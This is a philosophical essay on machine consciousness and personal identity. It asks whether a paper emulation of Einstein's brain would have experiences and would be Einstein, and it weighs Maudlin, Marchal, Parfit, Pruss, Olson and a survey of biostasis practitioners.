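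The evidence on whether feeling depends on metabolism doesn't favour Seth over Chalmers. Every conscious being we know of is alive, but each also has a brain with a certain organisation, and we have never seen either feature without the other in a being that could tell us whether it feels anything. Kanai and Ma say that anyone who thinks the biology is essential has to explain what it contributes, not just name the material. That is fair, but nobody has explained why organisation should produce feeling either, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their framework doesn't address this.

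### Between simulating and duplicating

Kanai and Ma think Searle's contrast between simulating a mind and duplicating one leaves out the most important possibility, which is that a system can *realise* the brain's organisation. A system simulates a brain if an observer can interpret its states as those of a brain, and duplicates the brain if it also has the same physical makeup. Realising the brain's organisation falls between the two. The system's own states must affect one another as the brain's do, including when someone interferes with them, and regardless of how anyone interprets them. Kanai and Ma call the view that consciousness depends on such organisation intrinsic computational functionalism.

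They illustrate this with a tiny machine that has two parts, *x* and *y*, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step *x* takes the old value of *y*. If the input is 0, *y* takes the old value of *x*; if the input is 1, it takes the opposite value. The output is always *x*. Suppose both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. Then the outputs, including the starting value, are

0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

If somebody reaches in after the first step and sets *y* to 0, they become

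0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

A lookup table like Block's could store the right outputs, but it would have no *y* to reset. A chain of components that uses a new part for each step would also give the right outputs, but holding *y* at 0 would mean fixing a different part at every step, whereas in the original machine we fix only one. Kanai and Ma conclude that the three systems behave identically but are organised differently, and that a theory of consciousness may treat them differently.

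They then prove that if consciousness depends only on organisation of this kind, and a machine has the same organisation as a conscious brain, the machine is conscious in the same way. They say that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also give an approximate version, because real brains are noisy. If a change of size *d* in organisation never changes experience by more than *L* × *d*, for some fixed number *L*, then a slightly inaccurate emulation has only slightly different experiences.

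This doesn't show that an emulation would be conscious, since the proof assumes that consciousness depends on organisation. But it does show that the storm argument fails, because calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it also realises what it simulates. A critic has to name something that the emulation lacks. Seth can name metabolism and Tononi can name integration in the hardware, so their objections survive, but Searle's fails, at least until he says what the causal powers are.

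Kanai and Ma reply that IIT may be wrong to analyse a computer by its hardware units. Choosing those units already imposes a description from outside, and combinations of units might better reveal the computer's own organisation. They also leave open the possibility that one system could have experiences at several scales at once, which IIT rules out. They don't claim to have refuted IIT on this point, and say that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on who is right.

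By their standard, the Einstein book resembles the machine with *x* and *y* more than the table, because each neuron keeps its own page throughout. If someone changes the charge written on page 12, the later firings change as they would have in Einstein's brain. But the book matches the brain only when the operator has finished a full round of updates. Halfway through a round, some pages are one step ahead of the others, and Einstein's brain was never in a state like that. Whether we may ignore these in-between states depends on which scale of description matters for consciousness, and Kanai and Ma leave that question open.

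### Water, troughs and spare machines

Their standard depends on what a system would do if someone changed its inputs or interfered with its parts. Any computationalist needs such a condition, because otherwise playing a recording of a computation would count as performing it. In "Computation and Consciousness" (1989), Tim Maudlin argued that the condition creates serious problems for computationalism.

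Maudlin imagines a computer made of water troughs and pipes, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. This ordinary machine runs a program that is supposed to produce an experience. He designs a second machine, Olympia, that goes through the same sequence of states as the ordinary machine does for one particular input. An arm moves along a row of troughs, filling and emptying them in an order he worked out in advance. Olympia doesn't run the program, since the arm would do the same thing whatever the input was.

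Maudlin now attaches spare copies of the ordinary machine, ready to take over wherever a different input would have made a difference. With the spares, Olympia would respond correctly to every input, so it seems to run the program after all. But on the input it actually gets, the spares never move. Maudlin thinks that whether there is an experience during a period depends on what physically happens in that period, so parts that do nothing can't matter. If he is right, Olympia either has the experience both with and without the spares, or has it in neither case. But it runs the program only with the spares attached, so it is hard to see how running the program could produce the experience.

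Marchal published a related argument in 1988. In it, a machine made of simple switches has a dream, and someone films every signal that passes between the switches. Later the machine goes through the dream again, but some of its switches have failed. The film, projected onto the machine, supplies each missing signal at the right place and time, so it seems that the dream should be the same. But more switches could fail, until the film was supplying all the signals, and a film doesn't compute anything.

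Maudlin sees the conflict as a reason to doubt computationalism, while Marchal keeps computationalism and gives up the idea that experience depends on a machine's physical activity. Few computationalists have followed Marchal. Most want to say that the ordinary machine has an experience because of what happens in its troughs.

Kanai and Ma try to defend that position by denying that idle parts count. In their two-part machine, *y* makes the right response to interference possible and also helps produce the next state at every step of the actual run. Olympia's spares only make the right response possible. So in their view, adding the spares doesn't give Olympia the right organisation, and Olympia has no experience whether or not it has them, while the ordinary machine may have experience. This is consistent with Maudlin's claim about idle parts, because the ordinary machine's working parts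 bring about each state differently from Olympia's.

This deals well with Olympia but less well with Marchal's film, in which the parts fail one by one. The Einstein book also has idle parts. The operator consults a neuron's list of connections only when that neuron fires, so if it stays silent for a minute, we could erase its list and he would write the same marks during that minute. If idle parts don't count, erasing the list makes no difference to the emulated Einstein. We could then replace the operator's sums one by one with instructions to write down the answers, until he was only copying out a script. Kanai and Ma would presumably say that there is no experience at the end, so it must stop or fade somewhere along the way. But Einstein's replies would be the same throughout, including any remarks about how he felt. Chalmers could point out that the organisation changes here, unlike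 in Joe's case, but a computationalist who uses Joe against Searle still has to explain why an emulated Einstein with fading experiences is any more plausible than Joe.

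## If there is a second subject, is it Einstein?

Suppose the doubts about consciousness are unfounded, and the emulation has a subject, distinct from the operator, who thinks and feels. When asked who he is, he says he is Albert Einstein. He can describe his desk at the patent office in Bern, and he misses his sister. His mind is exactly like Einstein's, but he could still be someone else, as could the woman who stepped out of the teleporter. The identity claim is true only if he is the same man who sat at that desk.

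His apparent memories don't settle whether he is Einstein. We normally say that someone remembers doing something only if he did it. So we would need to know whether he is Einstein before we could say that he remembers working at the patent office, rather than only seems to.

### Dead, alive, and twice over

In the simplest case, Einstein is dead when the operator opens the book. Only one subject has his memories and nobody else claims to be him, so there is no contradiction in saying that Einstein is back.

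Suppose that scientists made the book in 1954 without harming Einstein, and that a computer starts running it while he is still alive. Let E be Einstein before the recording, B the man who went home afterwards, and M the emulated subject.

1. B = E, since lying in a scanner doesn't turn anyone into someone else.
2. Suppose that M = E as well.
3. Then B = M, because identity is transitive.
4. But B ≠ M. B is drinking tea in Princeton and M isn't, and when they talk on the telephone, each has to ask what the other is thinking.
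5. So M ≠ E.

Cole used the transitivity of identity to separate the one who answers from the operator. If Einstein works through the book himself, the same reasoning separates the one who answers from Einstein. If the one who answers were Einstein, and Einstein is the operator, then the one who answers would be the operator, which contradicts the claim that they are separate.

Finally, suppose that Einstein is dead and the two operators are working from two copies of the book at once. Both emulated subjects are related to Einstein in exactly the same way. If both were Einstein, they would be one person, although neither is aware of the other's conversation. If only one were Einstein, nothing would explain why it was that one and not the other. So it seems that neither is Einstein. But then a subject running alone could be Einstein only because no one is using the second copy, and it is hard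 to see why that should matter.

### Overlapping memories

People who think the lone subject would be Einstein usually believe that a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, meaning that overlapping chains of memory, character and intention connect them. Direct memory alone isn't enough, as Thomas Reid showed in 1785 with a story about a brave officer. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As an officer, he captures an enemy's flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If identity required direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Overlapping chains avoid this contradiction because the officer's memories connect the general to the boy.

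This view fits how we recognise people. If Einstein's memories and character turned up in another body, his friends would look for him there. It also fits the lone emulation, whose first thoughts continue from the last ones in the record, much as a sleeper's morning thoughts continue from the evening's. The decades in between may not matter. Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, a post to the Everything List, imagines a machine that scans and destroys a traveller, stores the data for a year, and then rebuilds him. The traveller doesn't notice the delay. Marchal assumes that the traveller survives rather than arguing for it, since survival of this kind is part of what he means by computationalism.

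Defenders usually deal with two rival candidates by adding that continuity amounts to identity only if it doesn't branch. That removes the contradiction, but it makes a person's identity depend on distant events. The philosopher Alexander Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, imagines storing a robot called Robby on a disk and sending a second disk to a faraway star by spaceship. If someone restores only the disk on Earth, Robby continues to exist. If someone on the spaceship restores the other at the same moment, he doesn't, even though nothing on Earth is different.

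Imperfect continuity, as in a slightly defective book, is less of a problem. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, separate identity, which may come in degrees, from survival, which we usually treat as all or nothing. A man of eighty may have little in common mentally with the boy he was, but nobody thinks the boy died. When surgeons remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, her family says simply that she survived.

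### The animal that died in Princeton

Other philosophers, including Eric Olson, think a person is an organism. On their view, Einstein was an animal that was born in Ulm in 1879 and died in Princeton in April 1955. His family had his body cremated the day he died, but the pathologist Thomas Harvey kept the brain and cut it into about 240 blocks. If they are right, nothing anyone does with a book can bring Einstein back, and all three cases have the same answer.

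According to the main argument for this view, whenever Einstein sat thinking, a human animal was sitting in his chair. It had a healthy brain, so presumably it was thinking too. If Einstein was something other than the animal, there were two thinkers in the chair, and he could never have known which of them he was.

Opponents reply that the animal's head was also in the chair, with the same healthy brain in it, so this view also has too many thinkers. They also appeal to the common belief that Einstein would go with his brain if surgeons transplanted it, although the organism would apparently stay behind, as it would if they had moved a kidney. Olson can reasonably answer that we think the person goes with the brain because it carries what we care about in people, which may not be the same as identity. But then the emulated subject could matter to Einstein's friends in nearly every way that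 Einstein did, without being Einstein.

### One past and two futures

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley think a person can branch, so that both the man who goes home from the scanner and the emulated subject continue Einstein's life, and each can truly call Einstein's past his own. Their best argument is that if the two are alike in memory and character when they separate, preferring the one with the old body looks like a prejudice. With two books, even that difference is gone, because neither has the old body.

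Someone who accepts branching can say that Einstein continues in both people, but the five steps above rule out saying that both are numerically identical with one man. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to keep strict identity. He said that there were two people all along, who shared their early life as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. In that case, two men accepted Einstein's Nobel Prize, or ten if somebody opens ten copies of the book next century. Lewis could add that we rightly count them as one while they share everything, but it is still odd that the number of people in a room in 1922 should depend on how many copies of the book are opened later.

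The view has practical consequences too. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that for Cerullo and Wiley each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one is a death. They contrast this with Kenneth Hayworth's view that identity consists mainly in memories, so creating and deleting branches might sometimes be acceptable as long as the memories remain. If two operators each run a branch of Einstein for an afternoon and one stops for good, Cerullo would say that someone has died. Hayworth might say that it depends on whether the afternoon produced memories worth keeping.

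### Does it matter whether he is Einstein?

Derek Parfit thought that identity is the wrong thing to worry about in these cases. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, where either half is enough to carry on his memories and character. If only one operation succeeded, we would say he had survived. If both succeed, he can't be both of the resulting people, yet his relation to each contains everything it would have contained if the other operation had failed. Two successes instead of one can hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever their cause, and that identity matters only because it normally comes with them.

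On this view, Einstein in his last week could have taken nearly as much comfort in a finished book as in a successful operation. Once we know what the emulated subject remembers and how he came to remember it, the further question of whether he is really Einstein is empty, just as it may be empty to ask whether a club that re-forms years later with the same rules is the old club.

The hardest test of this view is the case where Einstein is still alive. Parfit describes a traveller who talks to his replica on Mars and learns that the scanner has damaged his own heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit held that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Few people in the traveller's place would be calm, though Parfit could attribute that to the belief he was trying to remove. Critics can also say that the argument shows only that identity isn't what matters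 when someone divides. It would then give no comfort in an ordinary death, where there is one book and nobody divides. But a man who cares about having a future like his own would presumably want the book opened, whether or not we say the person who wakes is him.

### A neuron at a time, or all at once

Many people who don't believe they could survive as a copy think they could survive a slow replacement of their neurons. Chalmers, who also used replacement to argue about consciousness, applied it to identity in a 2010 paper on superhuman AI. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of someone's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. No single step ends the person's existence, so by transitivity the person after 100 months is the one who began. But a copy made while the original is alive seems to be someone else, and destroying the original afterwards can hardly turn the copy into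 the original. Chalmers thought both arguments had force, even though we can speed up the replacement until it looks much like copying. He did not settle the matter, but said he would be happy to upload if he could do it gradually.

Wiley and Koene think this preference is a fallacy. They address someone who grants that both procedures work and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, but insists that the patient survives one and dies in the other. Their argument uses another procedure that shares features with both.

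- **Scan-and-copy:** technicians freeze the brain, slice it, scan it, and build an artificial brain from the data.
- **Instantaneous replacement:** billions of tiny devices enter the living brain, and each learns to do the work of one neuron. Then someone throws a master switch, and they all take over at once.
- **Gradual replacement:** the devices take over a few at a time.

If the technicians freeze the brain at the moment they would have thrown the switch, scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement turn the same mind into the same object. The two procedures differ in where the new parts are when they take over, and we can imagine any distance from zero upwards. Instantaneous and gradual replacement differ in speed, and we can imagine any speed. Wiley and Koene conclude that either all three procedures preserve identity or none does, but their argument doesn't establish which.

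Someone who prefers the gradual method can object that a chain of small differences may add up to a large one. Parfit himself described a series of operations that changes a man into Greta Garbo, a few cells and memories at a time, and no one thinks the small steps make him Garbo. A better objection is that only the gradual method has old and new neurons work together for a while, so each new part joins a brain that is already running.

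But this doesn't justify much slowness. Replacing 10^11 neurons over ten years means replacing about 300 a second, and doing it in one minute means replacing about 1.7 billion a second. A signal crosses a synapse in roughly a millisecond, so even in a minute old and new neurons would exchange signals many thousands of times. A minute should therefore satisfy someone who cares about overlap, yet most people who prefer the gradual method have years in mind. Overlap still distinguishes a one-minute replacement from an instantaneous one, so the last part of Wiley and Koene's argument fails unless they can show that working together for a minute makes no difference to who survives.

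Einstein's brain was cut into blocks, so it can no longer be replaced gradually. Wiley and Koene's argument applies to him only indirectly. If it succeeds, anyone who trusts gradual replacement must also trust a copy made from a record. That copy would still be an artificial brain. Wiley and Koene leave simulations out of the comparison, though they say a simulation should be enough on the theory of mind behind uploading. Their argument doesn't cover the further step from a simulation to an operator with a pencil.

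### Robby on paper

Pruss uses these puzzles to argue that the emulated subject isn't a person. He says the idea of a person requires that questions about identity have true answers, even if we can't find them. Responsibility depends on this, since you are responsible for a deed in the relevant way only if you are the one who did it. He then argues that these questions have no true answers for computers.

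Pruss asks whether Robby exists while he is switched off. A vacuum cleaner still exists when it is off, and sleepers exist without thinking, which suggests that Robby does too. But suppose we print all of Robby's memories on a long roll of paper, erase the electronic copy, take out his battery, and later have a typist or a trained monkey type everything back in. Pruss thinks Robby clearly doesn't exist while he is only a roll of paper, and he sees no deep difference between paper and a disk. There is a strong case for each answer, and he thinks only convention could decide between them. He also asks where Robby goes if two computers restore him at the same moment. Robby can't be both, nothing favours one over the other, and saying he is neither leads to the trouble with the spaceship. Pruss concludes that robots probably aren't persons.

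The Einstein book is in much the same position as the roll of paper, so if the argument works, it refutes the identity claim by refuting the subject claim. But Pruss points out what he calls a serious weakness in the argument. We can ask the same questions about people in comas, or about a man whose brain halves go into two bodies. If human beings are only molecules and the information in them, those questions don't always have answers either. So either human beings aren't persons, or persons don't always have a definite identity, or there is more to us than molecules and information. Pruss takes the last option and calls the extra thing a soul.

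Pruss's argument is consistent for someone who shares his belief in souls. Einstein would go wherever his soul went, and Pruss thinks a computer probably wouldn't get one. But nobody could check where a soul had gone. If another soul had replaced Einstein's one night in 1930, with all the memories intact, neither the man who woke up nor his wife would have noticed. Someone who doesn't believe in souls will more likely give up the premise that questions of identity always have an answer, as Parfit did. Without that premise, Pruss's argument has no more force against an emulated Einstein than against the original.

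### Helsinki, Washington and Moscow

Marchal considers duplication from the point of view of the person about to be copied, and asks what that person should expect. In his 2000 post, a machine scans and destroys a traveller in Brussels and rebuilds him in both Washington and Moscow. In later versions, the traveller starts in Helsinki and carries a diary, which the machine copies along with him. Before he presses the button, he has to write down what he will experience.

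Each copy wakes in a closed box, opens the door, sees one city, and gets a cup of coffee. Marchal counts a prediction as right only if both copies can later confirm it. "I will taste coffee" and "I will see one city, and I can't tell which" both pass. A prediction that names either Washington or Moscow fails because the copy in the other city can't confirm it, and "I will see both cities at once" fails for both copies. So although an observer can predict everything that will happen, the traveller can't predict which city he will see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and a large argument about physics depends on it.

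John Clark, another member of the list, has disputed this step for years. He says that once a machine can duplicate people, "he" and "the first-person experience" no longer refer to one thing, so Marchal hasn't asked a question. Everyone in Helsinki can predict that the man in Moscow will see Moscow and the man in Washington will see Washington. Even afterwards, nobody can say which city was the right answer. If "the Helsinki man" means whoever remembers being in Helsinki, the Helsinki man saw two cities.

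Clark doesn't claim that the traveller dies. In the thread *Aristotle the Nitwit*, Marchal suggests that a man made of matter would die if we gave him a digital body. Clark (2016) answers that he would not, because a computer is made of matter too. Marchal replies that Clark confuses first-person and third-person views. No one ever experiences seeing two cities, and each diary records only one.

Clark and Marchal each seem to be right about a different moment. While a copy is still in his closed box, "Which city am I in?" is a good question, because "I" means the man asking and there is one true answer, which he doesn't know. Clark's objection doesn't apply to him. But Marchal needs uncertainty in Helsinki, before there are two men, and there Clark has the better case. The traveller can't name a city that both copies will confirm, because the rule requires one answer for two men in different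 places. He would fail even if there were no fact he didn't know.

The case also assumes an answer to the question about Einstein. The traveller should expect to see one city or the other only if he continues in both copies, as the branching view holds. Olson would tell him to expect nothing, since the animal dies in Helsinki. If Einstein had asked in 1954 whether he would get up from the scanner or find himself in the book, Marchal would have told him to expect either. Clark would have said that there would be one man in each position, both would remember the question, and there was nothing more to know.

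Even those who side with Marchal have trouble quantifying the uncertainty. In a puzzle he once set the list, a second machine copies the man in Moscow to Sydney and Beijing after the Helsinki duplication. If each duplication is like a fair coin toss, the traveller's chance of ending up in Sydney is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if the three men at the end, in Washington, Sydney and Beijing, count equally, the chance is 1/3.

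### Two books in step

Subjects are harder to count when the copies don't differ. Suppose two operators in separate rooms follow the same book, hear the same questions and write the same marks. Any dice rolls the book requires would also have to match, or the two Einsteins would soon diverge. Is there one subject or two?

The argument for two subjects is that there are two processes. If one operator died, the other run would continue, and we could ask its Einstein a new question. It would be strange if asking it changed the number of people. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that a second identical run means twice as much experience. One of his reasons is that every possible experience occurs somewhere in a large enough universe, so if duplicates didn't count, relieving someone's pain wouldn't change how much pain there is.

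The argument for counting one subject is that nothing in the experience distinguishes the two. Marchal considers a traveller whom a machine copies into ten simulated environments, one of Washington and nine identical ones of Moscow. If every run counts, the chance of Moscow is 9/10. If runs that are indistinguishable from the inside count only once, it is 1/2. The second rule causes trouble for his own theory, he notes, because the theory includes a program that runs all possible programs and so continues each brain state in every possible way. A brain with *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2^*n* possible next inputs. If all of these count equally, he should expect to see static, since nearly all the combinations look random. We don't see static, so he says that either computationalism is false or the rule must be dropped. He then tries weighting whole histories, but admits that he has never managed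 to define the weights.

Anyone who doubts that such a program is running can ignore the static. Marchal sounds less inclined to count separately in a 2019 thread, *Superdeterminism in comics*. Discussing the branches that the universe divides into on some readings of quantum theory, he writes that it makes no sense to ask which branch one is on, because "we are always on many branches at once." If that also holds for books, there is one Einstein in both rooms until the questions differ.

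Pruss describes a case in which it is hard to say how many persons there are. Ten computers run the same intelligent program on the same input. An eleventh, which isn't intelligent, compares them and would correct any that went wrong, but none ever does. There seem to be ten persons, since a monitor that never intervenes can't merge ten minds into one. But the eleven machines also form one system running one very reliable program, which suggests one person, or eleven if we count the whole as well as the ten. Pruss finds it absurd that plugging in an idle monitor should create somebody. Even without the monitor, we could decide to treat the ten machines as a unit and accept the majority's answer, but that decision can't change how many persons there are.

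For Pruss this is more evidence that programs aren't persons. A computationalist can fairly reply that idle parts don't count, as Kanai and Ma said of Olympia's spares, so there are ten. The count is less clear if the operator has carbon paper under his page. The second set of marks is as complete as the first, but no one does any sums with it, so there is little reason to call it a second Einstein. If he checks each sum by doing it again on the carbon copy, one man is doing two sets of sums, and it is hard to say what further fact would determine how many Einsteins he is emulating.

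### What the practitioners expect

Some people have a personal stake in these questions because they hope to be revived from a preserved brain. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. Between April and June 2025, they invited 46 people, found through their own networks and a conference, and 22 replied. Most did research, and 41 percent had a role in preserving patients.

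The questionnaire asked respondents what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was complete and done as well as possible. It asked those who didn't want biostasis to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up for it would answer.

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect revival and continuity of experience | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards it | 3 (14%) |
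| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against it | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect no revival or continuity of experience | 4 (18%) |

73 percent at least leaned towards calling it revival, and 23 percent leaned the other way. The sample was so small that the majority would have fallen to 59 percent if three people had changed their minds. McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are likely to be optimists, with careers and sometimes money at stake, and that "mostly" and "fully" should have been separate answers. The wording also combines two things that Parfit would separate, since someone could expect an experience that continues their own without thinking that the person having it would be them.

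Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics, in which about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a survey, published in 2023, in which David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers about a teletransporter like the one that took the woman's body apart on Mars. Of the respondents, 40.1 percent considered going through it death, 35.2 percent considered it survival, 10.1 percent were undecided and 7.5 percent thought there was no fact of the matter.

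Such figures are useful for deciding what patients should be asked to consent to, but they are poor evidence about identity. Knowing how to preserve a synapse doesn't make someone an expert on whether a copy of it preserves a person, and the philosophers, who have studied the arguments, are close to evenly split.

Asking the emulated people wouldn't help either. As one of the 22 practitioners pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast will stay enthusiastic, and one of a sceptic will be unhappy to learn what it is running on. In April 1955 Einstein refused an operation that might have saved him, and reportedly said it was tasteless to prolong life artificially. If the book is accurate, its answers may include a similar objection to the book itself.
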